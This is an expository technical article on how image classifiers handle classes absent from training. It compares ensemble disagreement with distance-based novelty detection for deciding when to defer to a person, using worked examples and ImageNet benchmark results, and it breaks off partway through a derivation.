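# Unseen Classes and the Limits of Disagreement-Based Deferral

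## Known labels, unseen classes and two ways to decide when to defer

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. One trained only on photographs of cats and dogs has to label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and points out that the wrong label may even come with high confidence, since an aeroplane can have the features that separate cats from dogs while looking like neither. Training on more photographs of cats and dogs would not help, because the list has no correct label for an aeroplane.

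A common safeguard against a classifier's mistakes is to hand doubtful cases to a person. One way to find them is to train several models on the same data and check whether they disagree. This method can miss the aeroplane, because every model has to output one of the same two wrong labels, and if they all output "cat", the picture is not sent to a person. Another method ignores the labels and measures how much the input differs from the training data. Each method catches some cases that the other misses.

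A *known class* has labelled examples in the training data. An *unseen class* occurs in use but had no examples and no label in training. The *label space* is the full list of answers a classifier can give. Most classifiers rely on the assumption that the classes on this list are the only ones that exist. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls this the closed-set assumption.

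The obvious fix is to add an "anything else" label and supply examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not reliably for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Nobody can collect examples of everything a system might meet, so the extra label covers only the kinds of unfamiliar input its makers anticipated.

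### Why the probabilities always add up to one

Most neural-network classifiers compute one score for each known class and then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the scores for an input $x$ are $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the probability of class $j$ is

$$P(y=j \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{v_i}}.$$

The denominator sums over the known classes, so their probabilities add up to one for any input. *Softmax confidence* is the largest of these probabilities.

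Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give "cat" a probability of 73%. Scores of −3 and −4, which might come from an image with very little of either animal in it, also give 73%, so the confidence doesn't reflect how low both scores are. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that in classifiers that draw a boundary between classes, confidence rises with distance from the boundary, so an unseen input far out on the "cat" side gets the wrong label with very high confidence. In the two-class softmax, widening the gap between the scores from 1 to 10 raises the confidence from 73% to above 99.99%.

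### Adding the answer "unknown"

Face recognition engineers met the problem early, because a security camera records many people who are not in the database. They dealt with it mainly in testing, where a system should accept its best match only if the match scores above some threshold. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the general task. An open-set recogniser must output either one of the known classes or "unknown", and a fair test of it must include classes left out of training.

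Their illustration is a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a flat plane between the examples. The plane cuts the whole space of possible images in two, and everything on one side counts as "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon falls on that side and becomes a dog. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space, and they measure the danger of labelling it by

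$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 if the classifier answers "dog" and 0 if it does not, $O$ is the open space that gets the label "dog", and $S_O$ is a large ball containing both that space and the training examples of dogs. The ratio is the share of "dog" territory that no dog example supports. A good recogniser keeps this quantity low together with its ordinary error on the training data. Their own method adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that "dog" covers a slab instead of half of everything.

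Three years later, Bendale and Boult's *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* extended the idea to neural networks. In one example, a network with a thousand known classes labels a picture of rocks "baseball". Their replacement for softmax, OpenMax, compares the network's scores for an input with the average scores of correctly classified training images from the leading classes. As the distance grows, it moves probability to an extra "unknown" class. They tested it on 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from unseen classes, and 15,000 synthetic images that other researchers had built to make networks give wrong labels with high confidence. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network did, but rejecting every answer with low softmax confidence achieved about 6,400 of that gain. A confidence threshold is therefore useful, but Bendale and Boult found that only a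 small fraction of unseen inputs get the uniformly low probabilities it needs.

An older use of confidence thresholds is to avoid mistaking one known class for another. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) list this task as separate from open set recognition because a classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs still works under the closed-set assumption. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the same field, summarizes the difference as "uncertain is not unknown".

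### Deferring when the models disagree

Deferring means passing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's label. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes it as one more output beside the labels. The loss depends on the model's error if the model answers and on the person's error if it defers. Deferring is therefore better when the person is more likely to be right than the model's most probable label, which can happen because the person has information the model lacks. This comparison is unreliable for the aeroplane, because the model's 73% confidence in "cat" assumes that the picture shows a cat or a dog, when the true probability of a cat is zero.

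Disagreement between models can help find the cases worth deferring without trusting any single model's confidence. This is a form of what El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named selective classification, in which a classifier answers fewer cases to get more of them right. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule for assigning labels, and it is *data-consistent* if it fits the training data. The strictest policy is to answer only when all data-consistent hypotheses give the same label. If the true rule is among them, a unanimous answer must be correct. With an unseen class, the true rule is not among them, because it gives the aeroplane a label that none of them can give. Agreement therefore does not rule out a missing class.

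Nobody can run every data-consistent neural network, so engineers use a sample. An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task and used together. Valdenegro-Toro describes the usual method, in which the members (typically five) share their training data and design and differ only in the random numbers from which training starts. Each member reaches a somewhat different solution of about equal accuracy. In *disagreement-based deferral*, the system shows the input to every member, acts if their answers agree, and passes the case to a person if they do not.

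*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test to decide whether enough models agree for the ensemble to answer. The test counts the votes for the two leading labels and calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided. If the probability is below a chosen level, the ensemble answers; otherwise it abstains. At a level of 5%, ten models may answer on a vote of nine to one (probability 2.1%) but not on eight to two (10.9%). Five models can never answer at that level, since even a unanimous vote has a probability of 6.25%. On seven standard datasets, ensembles of ten abstained on 1 to 5% of cases in most settings.

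The test guarantees only a limit on the chance that the ensemble's answer differs from the label that models trained in this way most often give. Black and colleagues note that this label need not be the true one. They wanted to stop retrained models from reversing each other's decisions in areas such as credit and medicine.

Counting votes throws away how confident each member was. A finer measure is *ensemble mutual information*, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, is zero when all the probability sits on one label and highest when it is evenly spread. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$,

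$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

Two members and two labels are enough to show how it behaves.

| Predictions of the two members | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give "cat" 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One gives "cat" 90%, the other "dog" 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both give "cat" 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

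In the first row, each member's prediction is as uncertain as possible, but the mutual information is zero because the predictions are identical. The last row could equally describe the aeroplane or a clear photograph of a cat.

Li and colleagues argue that no improvement in measuring disagreement would remove this difficulty. As the number of cat and dog photographs grows, they reason, the data leave less doubt about which parameters are right, and disagreement shrinks towards zero, even though the model may still be shown an aeroplane. The argument is sound for a model whose parameters the data can fully determine. The data don't fully determine the parameters of a large network, so ensemble members that agree perfectly on cats and dogs may still disagree about an aeroplane. An ensemble can therefore detect an unseen class, but whether it does depends on how its members happen to generalise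 beyond the training data.

### Deferring when the input is unlike the training data

*Novelty detection* scores how unlike the training data an input is, whatever label the models give it. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, so most methods work in *feature space*, the internal numerical description of an input that a trained network computes before it chooses a label. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a much-used score of this kind. They run the training images through the finished network, record the features $f(x)$ of each, and compute the average $\mu_c$ for every known class $c$. They also compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all the classes, which describes how widely the examples scatter around their class centres in each direction. The novelty score of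 a new input is its squared *Mahalanobis distance* from the nearest centre:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance into units of ordinary variation. Suppose two features are uncorrelated and examples of a class typically differ from the centre by 1 in the first and by 5 in the second. An input that differs from the centre by 5 in only the first feature is five units away, which is very unusual, while one that differs by 5 in only the second is one unit away, like many training examples.

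To set the threshold, the engineer scores known-class examples held out from training and picks a value that most of them, usually 95%, fall below. The system then defers on any input that scores above the threshold. Lee and colleagues tested a refined version of the score on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. It flagged 90.9% of images from a separate collection of scenes while accepting 95% of the known images. The best earlier method, which relied on softmax confidence, flagged 45.6%.

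Results like this depend heavily on what the unseen class looks like. *Far* unseen classes resemble no known class and are easier to flag. *Near* unseen classes closely resemble some known class, and their features may lie among those of ordinary training examples. The network learned its features to tell the known classes apart, and nothing in that training pushed it to learn features that would distinguish an unseen class from them.

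Disagreement-based deferral and novelty detection thus use different criteria. Disagreement-based deferral depends on whether the ensemble's members agree on which known label fits, while novelty detection depends on whether the input is like the training data. A photograph too dark to tell a cat from a dog may cause disagreement even though the training data contain plenty of dark photographs. The members may also agree on a label for an aeroplane, even though it lies far from every class centre. Li and colleagues object that neither criterion establishes what matters, which is whether the input comes from a class absent from training. For example, a novelty detector may well flag a pencil drawing of a dog because it is unlike any photograph of one, even though the correct label, "dog", is among the known labels.

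### Scoring a detector

Researchers use two numbers to compare such detectors. For example, twenty known-class inputs might have novelty scores equal to the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and five unseen-class inputs might score 10.5, 16.5, 19.5, 25 and 30.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unseen-class input scores above a randomly chosen known-class input. Here there are 100 pairs. The unseen input at 10.5 scores above ten known inputs, the next two score above sixteen and nineteen, and the last two score above all twenty. That makes 85 pairs in which the unseen input scores higher, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. A detector can fall below 0.5 if it tends to score unseen-class inputs as more familiar than known-class ones.

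The *false-positive rate* is the share of unseen-class inputs that the detector accepts as known, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 19, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 known inputs (95%). It also accepts two of the five unseen-class inputs, those at 10.5 and 16.5, so the false-positive rate is 40%. Even though the AUROC is 0.85, the system would act on a wrong label for 40% of the unseen-class inputs at this threshold.

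Neither number depends on how common unseen classes are. If one input in a thousand belongs to an unseen class, the same threshold unnecessarily sends about fifty known-class inputs in every thousand to the person, and it sends the unseen-class input to them three times out of five.

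## A worked example with two known classes and one missing class

An invented example, small enough to calculate by hand, shows exactly how the two kinds of deferral differ. A machine sorts seeds into two known classes, A and B, by colour, $x_1$, and length, $x_2$, both measured from a fixed midpoint. In the training data, the A seeds scatter around the point (−2, 0) and the B seeds around (2, 0). Within each class, both measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Distances below are given in "spreads", where one spread is one standard deviation.

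The ensemble has five members. Each computes the score $x_1 + a x_2$ and outputs B if the score is positive and A if it is negative. They differ only in the weight $a$ that they give to length, which is −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The logistic function turns the score into a probability:

$$P_a(\mathrm{B} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(x_1 + a x_2)}}.$$

Colour alone separates the two classes, so all five rules work. Even the two with the largest weights mislabel fewer than one known-class seed in 20,000, and all five would almost certainly make no mistakes on a training set of a few hundred seeds. The training seeds all have similar lengths, so they provide little evidence about how much weight to give length.

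In this example, disagreement-based deferral accepts a seed only when all five members output the same label, and defers otherwise. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance. Because the scatter is the same in every direction, this is the number of spreads between the seed and the nearer class centre. The share of a class that lies more than $t$ spreads from its centre is $e^{-t^2/2}$, so a threshold of 2.45 spreads accepts 95% of known-class seeds.

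### Four seeds

A seed of weed C, an unseen class, has the measurements (3, 6). The five members give it scores of 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2, and their probabilities of B run from 97.3% to 99.98%. All five output B, so the machine acts on the wrong label. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.065 bits and the members' own entropies average 0.056 bits, which leaves an ensemble mutual information of 0.008 bits (0.006 nats), out of a maximum of 1 bit. The novelty detector defers because the seed lies 12.2 spreads from the centre of B.

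Weed D, also an unseen class, has the same length but a colour between those of the known classes, at (0.3, 6). Its scores are −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, so two members output A and three output B. The mutual information is 0.31 and the nearer centre is 12.5 spreads away, so both methods pass this seed to a person.

Class E consists of seeds with a fungus inside that changes neither their colour nor their length. One of them lies at (2, 0), the centre of B. Every ensemble member gives B a probability of 98.2%, so the mutual information is zero, and the distance to the centre of B is also zero. If E seeds scatter as B seeds do, any detector that uses only these two measurements has an AUROC of 0.5, however many members the ensemble has. Detecting E seeds would require another measurement. With photographs, the distinguishing feature may be visible in the image but absent from feature space,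 as Li and colleagues found with dogs and cats.

The last seed is a true B that grew longer than usual in a wet summer and lies at (2, 3). Its scores run from 1.4 to 2.6, and all five members output B. The novelty detector still sends it to a person, even though the members classified it correctly, because it is six spreads from the centre of B.

| Seed | Votes for B | Mutual information | Distance in spreads | Disagreement-based deferral | Novelty detection |
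|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weed C at (3, 6) | 5 of 5 | 0.008 | 12.2 | Acts, wrongly | Defers |
| Weed D at (0.3, 6) | 3 of 5 | 0.31 | 12.5 | Defers | Defers |
| Infected seed E at (2, 0) | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | Acts, wrongly | Acts, wrongly |
| Long B seed at (2, 3) | 5 of 5 | 0.010 | 6.0 | Acts, correctly | Defers needlessly |

The ensemble could defer on weed C if a threshold on mutual information replaced the vote. Weed C's mutual information is only 0.008, but that is higher than the value for more than 99% of known-class seeds, so a threshold that accepts 95% of those seeds would defer on it. The long B seed has a slightly higher value, 0.010, so any threshold that defers on weed C also defers on the long B seed. The result also depends on where the weed lies. At (6, 6) its mutual information would be 0.00002, lower than for about three-quarters of known-class seeds, even though that point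 is 14.4 spreads from the centre of B.

According to Valdenegro-Toro, engineers usually expect this kind of uncertainty to be low inside the training set, probably zero, and high outside it. In the example, it is high only in certain directions. The boundaries of the five rules are straight lines that cross at the midpoint between the classes, and the vote splits only for seeds between the outermost lines. That region is a narrow double wedge that points up and down and covers 45 of the 360 degrees around the midpoint. An unseen class in a random direction therefore splits the vote about one time in eight, whatever its distance from the midpoint.

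### What a unanimous answer guarantees

The five rules agree on weed C and are all wrong, which seems to contradict El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee for unanimous answers. To prove the guarantee, let $F$ be the full list of hypotheses, $V$ those that fit the training data, and $f^*$ the true rule. If $f^*$ is in $F$, it is also in $V$, because it labels every training example correctly. Then, when every member of $V$ gives an input the label $y$, $f^*$ does too, so $y$ is right.

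They also showed that no other policy with the same guarantee can answer more often. Suppose a policy answers B on an input where a hypothesis consistent with the data gives A. That hypothesis might be the true one, so the policy can't guarantee zero errors.

Such caution could in principle mean deferring on nearly everything. For a finite list it does not. With $m$ training examples, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of those examples, the share of inputs that get an answer is at least

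$$1 - \frac{|F| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

For five rules, a thousand training seeds and $\delta$ = 5%, the machine would answer at least 99.35% of the time.

The bound on how often the machine answers holds only if new seeds come from the same source as the training seeds. The guarantee of no errors doesn't need this assumption, because its proof deals with one input at a time. For example, if the rule with $a = 0$ is the true rule for telling A from B, then the unanimous answer on the long B seed had to be correct, even though no training seed was nearly as long.

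The promise does require the true rule to be on the list, and with weed C, as with the aeroplane, it is not. The missing rule labels every A seed A and every B seed B, so it fits the training data perfectly, and no further data on A and B would count against it. If one seed in a hundred belonged to unseen classes scattered in random directions far from the midpoint, the five rules would agree on seven-eighths of those seeds, and about nine in every thousand of the machine's answers would be wrong, compared with zero under the theorem.

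The five members were a poor sample of the rules that the data allow, and checking all of those rules would have caught the weed. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an exact test that covers every straight-line rule at once, whatever its weight on length or its starting point. It adds the new input to the training data twice, once with the label A and once with the label B, and checks each time whether some straight line still separates the classes. If one does in both cases, data-consistent rules disagree about the input and the machine defers. Under this test, the machine would defer on weed C. A rule with $a = -0.6$ gives the weed a score of −0.6, and so the label A, but mislabels only about three known-class seeds in 10,000, so it would probably fit a training set of a few hundred seeds without a mistake.

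But consulting all of them would not catch a weed at (10, 0), which is 16 spreads from the centre of B. The B seeds lie directly between it and the A seeds, so every straight-line rule that fits the data labels it B. Using the larger list can also make the classifier defer too often when there are no unseen classes. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of training examples for which the straight-line rules that fit the data agree on essentially no new input, so the classifier essentially never answers. They also show that if the known classes follow bell curves, as the seeds do, the share of answered inputs approaches 100% as the training data grow.

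A more direct repair would be to let the hypotheses output "other" as well as A and B. The true rule, with C renamed "other", is then among the hypotheses, and the theorem applies again. But the machine would now defer on every seed that was not in the training data. Any rule that fits the data can be changed to output "other" for one new seed and still fit, so the hypotheses no longer agree on that seed. For the machine to classify any new seeds, its makers have to restrict where unseen classes may lie. The natural restriction is that they lie away from the known examples. Novelty detection makes this assumption, and class E violates it.

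### Whether more data makes the disagreement vanish

Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as known-class data grow. Their objection concerns an idealised ensemble that includes every possible setting of a model's parameters, weighted by how plausible each is given the training data. Statisticians call this weighting the posterior distribution. With unlimited data it shrinks to a single setting, so disagreement disappears. If disagreement measured whether an input comes from an unseen class, its disappearance would imply that unseen classes no longer exist. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that disagreement measures something else.

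Their experiment uses ResNet-18, an image network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and trained a single linear layer on top to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart. They represented the remaining uncertainty about that layer's parameters with the Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the best-fitting values, and then mapped the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection of unseen inputs worsened, approaching that of an ordinary model with one fixed setting of the parameters.

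Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, work out how fast the disagreement should shrink. With two classes and plenty of data, the mutual information at an input $x$ is approximately

$$I(x) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}[p(x)]}{2\,p(x)\,(1-p(x))},$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of one class and the variance comes from doubt about the parameters. That variance is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so a hundred times as many examples leave about a hundredth of the mutual information. The result covers every input, including those from unseen classes. It rests on two main conditions: some setting of the parameters must describe the known classes exactly, and enough data must be able to single that setting out.

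The seeds satisfy the second condition, because only the weight $a$ is uncertain. With a hundred times as many training seeds, the plausible weights narrow about tenfold, to −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. Weed D, on which the vote split three to two, now gets scores from 0.18 to 0.42. All five members output B, so the machine acts on a wrong label that an ensemble trained on fewer seeds would have sent to a person. Weed D's mutual information falls from 0.31 to 0.005, and the wedge in which the vote splits narrows from 45 degrees to less than 5. The distances, measured in spreads, don't change, so the novelty detector still flags both weeds.

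Li and colleagues are right about a vote and about any fixed threshold. Their argument is weaker against a threshold that the engineer resets as the data grow. Mutual information shrinks in roughly the same proportion for known-class seeds as for weed C, so the order of the seeds hardly changes. Weed C's mutual information drops from 0.008 to 0.00005 but is still higher than that of more than 99% of known-class seeds. AUROC depends only on the order, so it need not fall. Detection probably got worse in the experiment because the score was the softmax confidence of an averaged prediction, which reflects both the disagreement between models and the uncertainty within each of them. Only the disagreement shrinks with more data, so its contribution to the score gradually disappears.

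### Models that the data do not pin down

The other weak point is whether the data really settle a network's parameters. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove a result that holds without that condition. With the exact posterior, adding examples from the same source can't raise the mutual information at any input, on average over the examples one might draw. Their proof also gives the size of the drop. For one added example it is

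$$I(x)_{\text{before}} - \mathbb{E}\big[I(x)_{\text{after}}\big] = I(Y; Y') \geq 0,$$

where $Y$ is the model's label for the input in question, $Y'$ is the label of the added example, and $I(Y; Y')$ is the amount that knowing one tells about the other, given the data so far.

By this identity, another labelled cat or dog reduces disagreement about an aeroplane only as far as it helps predict the label the model would give the aeroplane. In the seed example, another training seed helps a good deal, because each one carries a little information about $a$, and $a$ decides the label of weed D. A model flexible enough to treat aeroplanes independently of cats and dogs would learn nothing about aeroplanes from another cat or dog, so the drop in disagreement would be zero. The members could go on disagreeing about aeroplanes however many cats and dogs they had seen.

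Large networks fall somewhere between these extremes. Jain and Bates concede that both of their conditions look "tenuous" for deep networks. But the experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks left only one linear layer uncertain, so it is much more like the seeds than like an ensemble of networks trained separately from the start.

Jain and Bates also measured where the disagreement in real ensembles comes from. They trained one ensemble on the full training data and others on copies with randomly reweighted examples, then compared the disagreement due to the random numbers used in training with the disagreement due to which examples happened to be in the data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, the part due to the examples was 11% as large as the part due to training randomness. With only 900 images of skin lesions, it was 66% as large. Members of an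 ensemble therefore disagree mainly because training can produce many different models from the same data. This is some reason to doubt that more data alone would make them agree, though these measurements don't establish what happens as the amount of data grows without limit.

Fellaji and colleagues varied the amount of data from 0.5% of the training set to all of it, using ensembles of ten small networks. On handwritten digits, the average mutual information fell at every step to a larger training set, as the theory requires. On CIFAR-10, it fell in only 42% of the steps. Larger networks mostly disagreed less, although they were expected to disagree more because they have more ways to fit the same data. Since the theorem holds for the exact posterior, Fellaji and colleagues conclude that these ensembles approximate it poorly.

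Both studies measured disagreement on test images from the known classes. They are evidence that ensembles don't follow the theory Li and colleagues rely on, but not that ensembles would disagree about an aeroplane. Fellaji and colleagues propose creating the missing disagreement by training each member with a slight bias towards a different known class, equivalent to one fake example for every twenty real ones. In their tests on unfamiliar images, this raised the average AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.86 for those trained on digits.

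### Disagreement at a great distance

Even flexible networks become simple far from their training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) study networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its class scores change at a constant rate. If one measurement of an input grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a last region that it never leaves. There the gaps between the scores generally keep widening, so the softmax probabilities approach fixed values, usually with nearly all the probability on one class. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the mutual information of an ensemble also approaches a fixed value, provided that in each member's last region every class score changes with the growing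 measurement.

They infer that such ensembles cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because a good detector should become increasingly uncertain as an input moves away. But the theorem establishes only that the mutual information stops changing, not whether it stops at a low or high value.

The seed classifiers can do either. If weed C moves to the right, with $x_1$ growing and its length fixed at 6, every member becomes more certain of B and the mutual information goes to zero. If it moves upwards, with its colour fixed at 3, the member with $a = -0.2$ switches to predicting A once the length passes 15, and the member with $a = -0.1$ does so once it passes 30. The members with positive weights become certain of B. The mutual information climbs to about 0.97, close to the maximum. The member with $a = 0$ does not use length, so it falls outside the theorem's condition, but its prediction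 is constant in this direction. This ensemble can therefore detect an unseen class far from the data easily or not at all, depending on whether its members' rules happen to give different predictions there.

Ulmer and Cinà saw some of this variety when they trained networks on two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test pattern. An ordinary ensemble showed large, open-ended regions of constant uncertainty, while an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members showed them much less. Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection could succeed with sufficiently diverse members, but expect it to be unreliable.

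Ensembles do better on photographs than the seeds might suggest. *probly* (2026) reports that an ensemble's disagreement clearly outperforms a single network's uncertainty for images that resemble no known class. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of uncertainty on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that mutual information is the most reliable at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, though the ranking can depend on how the unfamiliar images differ from the training data.

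## ImageNet networks shown classes they were never taught

*Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022) reports that 105 of 484 image classifiers labeled the same photograph of a viceroy butterfly "fox squirrel". None of them could have labeled it correctly, because "viceroy" was not among their thousand known classes. If the classifiers had picked their wrong labels at random, the expected number choosing "fox squirrel" would be below one. The mistake must come from something the 105 have in common, perhaps their training photographs.

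An ensemble of any of these 105 classifiers would agree on "fox squirrel", so disagreement-based deferral would not send the photograph to a person. Five classifiers drawn at random from the 484 would all belong to this group only about once in 2,200 draws. But the members of a real ensemble usually share one design as well as their training data, so their mistakes are probably more alike than those of randomly chosen classifiers.

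### Grading 12,563 unseen classes

All 484 classifiers assign each image to one of the thousand classes in the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Galil and colleagues took their unseen classes from a much larger version, ImageNet-21K, after removing the thousand known classes and any broader or narrower terms for them. They removed "bear", for example, because "brown bear" is a known class and a photograph of a bear may well show one. They also removed every class with fewer than 200 photographs, and kept 200 photographs of each of the 12,563 classes that remained.

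Galil and colleagues then graded the classes by difficulty, separately for each classifier. The grade is the classifier's average softmax confidence on 150 photographs of the class. A higher average means a harder class, because a confidence threshold is more likely to accept its photographs as known. The researchers sorted the classes by this average and picked eleven groups of a thousand neighbouring classes each, spaced evenly from the easiest to the hardest. They tested each classifier on the remaining 50 photographs of each class. Every classifier's AUROC fell as the difficulty rose, and at the hardest level it was close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

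The hard classes mostly differed from one classifier to another. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a revised study with 525 classifiers, reports that most unseen classes appeared at each of the eleven difficulty levels for at least one classifier. In the 2022 study, the only classes that fell at the same level for all classifiers were a few at the hardest level, including the viceroy, which is therefore an extreme case.

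This is encouraging for ensembles, because one member's confident mistake may coincide with another member's doubt. The evidence is limited, though, because the levels show only how confident each classifier was, not which label it chose. Two classifiers can choose the same wrong label with very different confidence, and a vote would then count them as agreeing.

The squirrel label was also unusual for a viceroy. Classifiers usually mistook viceroys for monarch butterflies, a known class that looks very similar but lacks the black line across the viceroy's hindwing. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. Five classifiers would therefore agree on "monarch" for at least 3% of the photographs if their mistakes were independent, and for more than half if they all made the mistake on the same photographs.

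The training data for some of the classifiers included photographs of viceroys. These classifiers were trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on the thousand standard classes, which do not include "viceroy". They still labeled most viceroys as monarchs.

Better models are better at detecting most unseen classes, but their advantage is much smaller for the hardest ones. Across the 525 classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that accuracy on known classes had a rank correlation of 0.65 with detection of unseen ones, but the correlation was weaker at the two hardest levels. The best version of CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, beat 96% of the other models on average over the eleven levels but was below the median at the hardest. Galil and colleagues suspect that the wording of the descriptions caused this, since "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" are similar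 as text.

### Disagreement compared with plain uncertainty

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) measured the disagreement within an ensemble, whereas the earlier tests scored one model at a time. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network from the mid-2010s, on 200 ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each copy mislabelled an average of 19.0% of test images from the known classes, while their averaged prediction mislabelled 16.3%.

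Xia and Bouganis then showed the networks nine collections of images from outside the 200 classes. One contained other ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones. Others contained everyday objects, species, textures, medical images or random noise. The last, ImageNet-O, contains images its makers chose because a trained network gave them confident wrong labels.

The table compares several scores for detecting images from unseen classes. The simplest is the entropy of one network's prediction. For an ensemble, the score can be the average of the members' entropies or the mutual information, which measures only their disagreement. The table gives each score's false-positive rate (lower is better) at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images.

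| Unseen images | Entropy of one network | Average entropy of five | Mutual information of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ImageNet classes | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| Objects (Caltech-45) | 64% | 59% | 79% |
| Objects (Open Images) | 71% | 67% | 78% |
| Species (iNaturalist) | 59% | 52% | 90% |
| Textures | 54% | 48% | 62% |
| Colonoscopy frames | 43% | 32% | 76% |
| Bowel tissue under a microscope | 41% | 34% | 89% |
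| Random noise | 65% | 66% | 77% |
| ImageNet-O | 80% | 79% | 74% |
| Mean | 62% | 57% | 79% |

Disagreement was the worst of the three alarms on every collection except ImageNet-O. Although it needs five networks, on average it missed more images of unseen classes than the entropy of a single network did. Besides missing images that resemble the known classes, it accepted 89% of the tissue images, which look nothing like ordinary photographs.

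The disagreement was somewhat informative, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.89 on every collection and an average of 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the entropy of one network. The difference is much larger at the threshold an engineer would use. On the species images, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.82, but the threshold on it still accepted nine images in ten.

Xia and Bouganis explain the result by noting that mutual information is high only when the members disagree confidently. Most unseen images instead make each member unsure, and members that are unsure in a similar way don't disagree much. In an invented example, two members both spread their probability evenly over the same ten labels for an unseen image. The average entropy is 3.3 bits, but the mutual information is zero. For a photograph of a husky, a known class, one member gives "husky" 90% and "wolf" 10%, and the other gives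 the reverse. The average entropy is then only 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore rank the husky as more suspicious than the unseen image, while one based on entropy would do the opposite.

ImageNet-O fits this explanation. Its makers chose images that produce confident mistakes, so the members are more often confident, which gives them more room to disagree. Mutual information had the highest AUROC of any score there, 0.79. The way the images were selected probably helped as well, because a second network can expose a mistake that is peculiar to one network. Galil and colleagues point out that ImageNet-O's makers picked images that were hard for one particular ResNet-50, and every other model they tested did better on the dataset.

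These numbers are for mutual information, and a system that counts votes could behave differently. In the example with ten equally likely labels, a tiny change in the probabilities would change a member's top label, so two members could vote for different labels while their mutual information stayed near zero, and the system would defer. Xia and Bouganis did not test votes, but a vote would also split over many known-class images, because each network mislabelled about a fifth of them.

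### Why an ensemble can help when its disagreement does not

Two results in the table seem to conflict. Disagreement between networks is a poor way to detect unseen images, yet averaging the entropies of five networks detects them better than using one network. Xia and Bouganis suggest treating each network as a separate detector. One network may be overconfident on a particular texture and another on a particular plant. If they make their detection errors on different images, averaging their scores lets each compensate for the other's errors. The networks do have to differ, but they don't have to disagree about the label of any given unseen image.

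They support this with a standard inequality. Convert each member's entropy into a probability $q_m$ that the image is unseen. For an image that really is unseen, the logarithmic loss of the averaged probability is never greater than the members' average loss:

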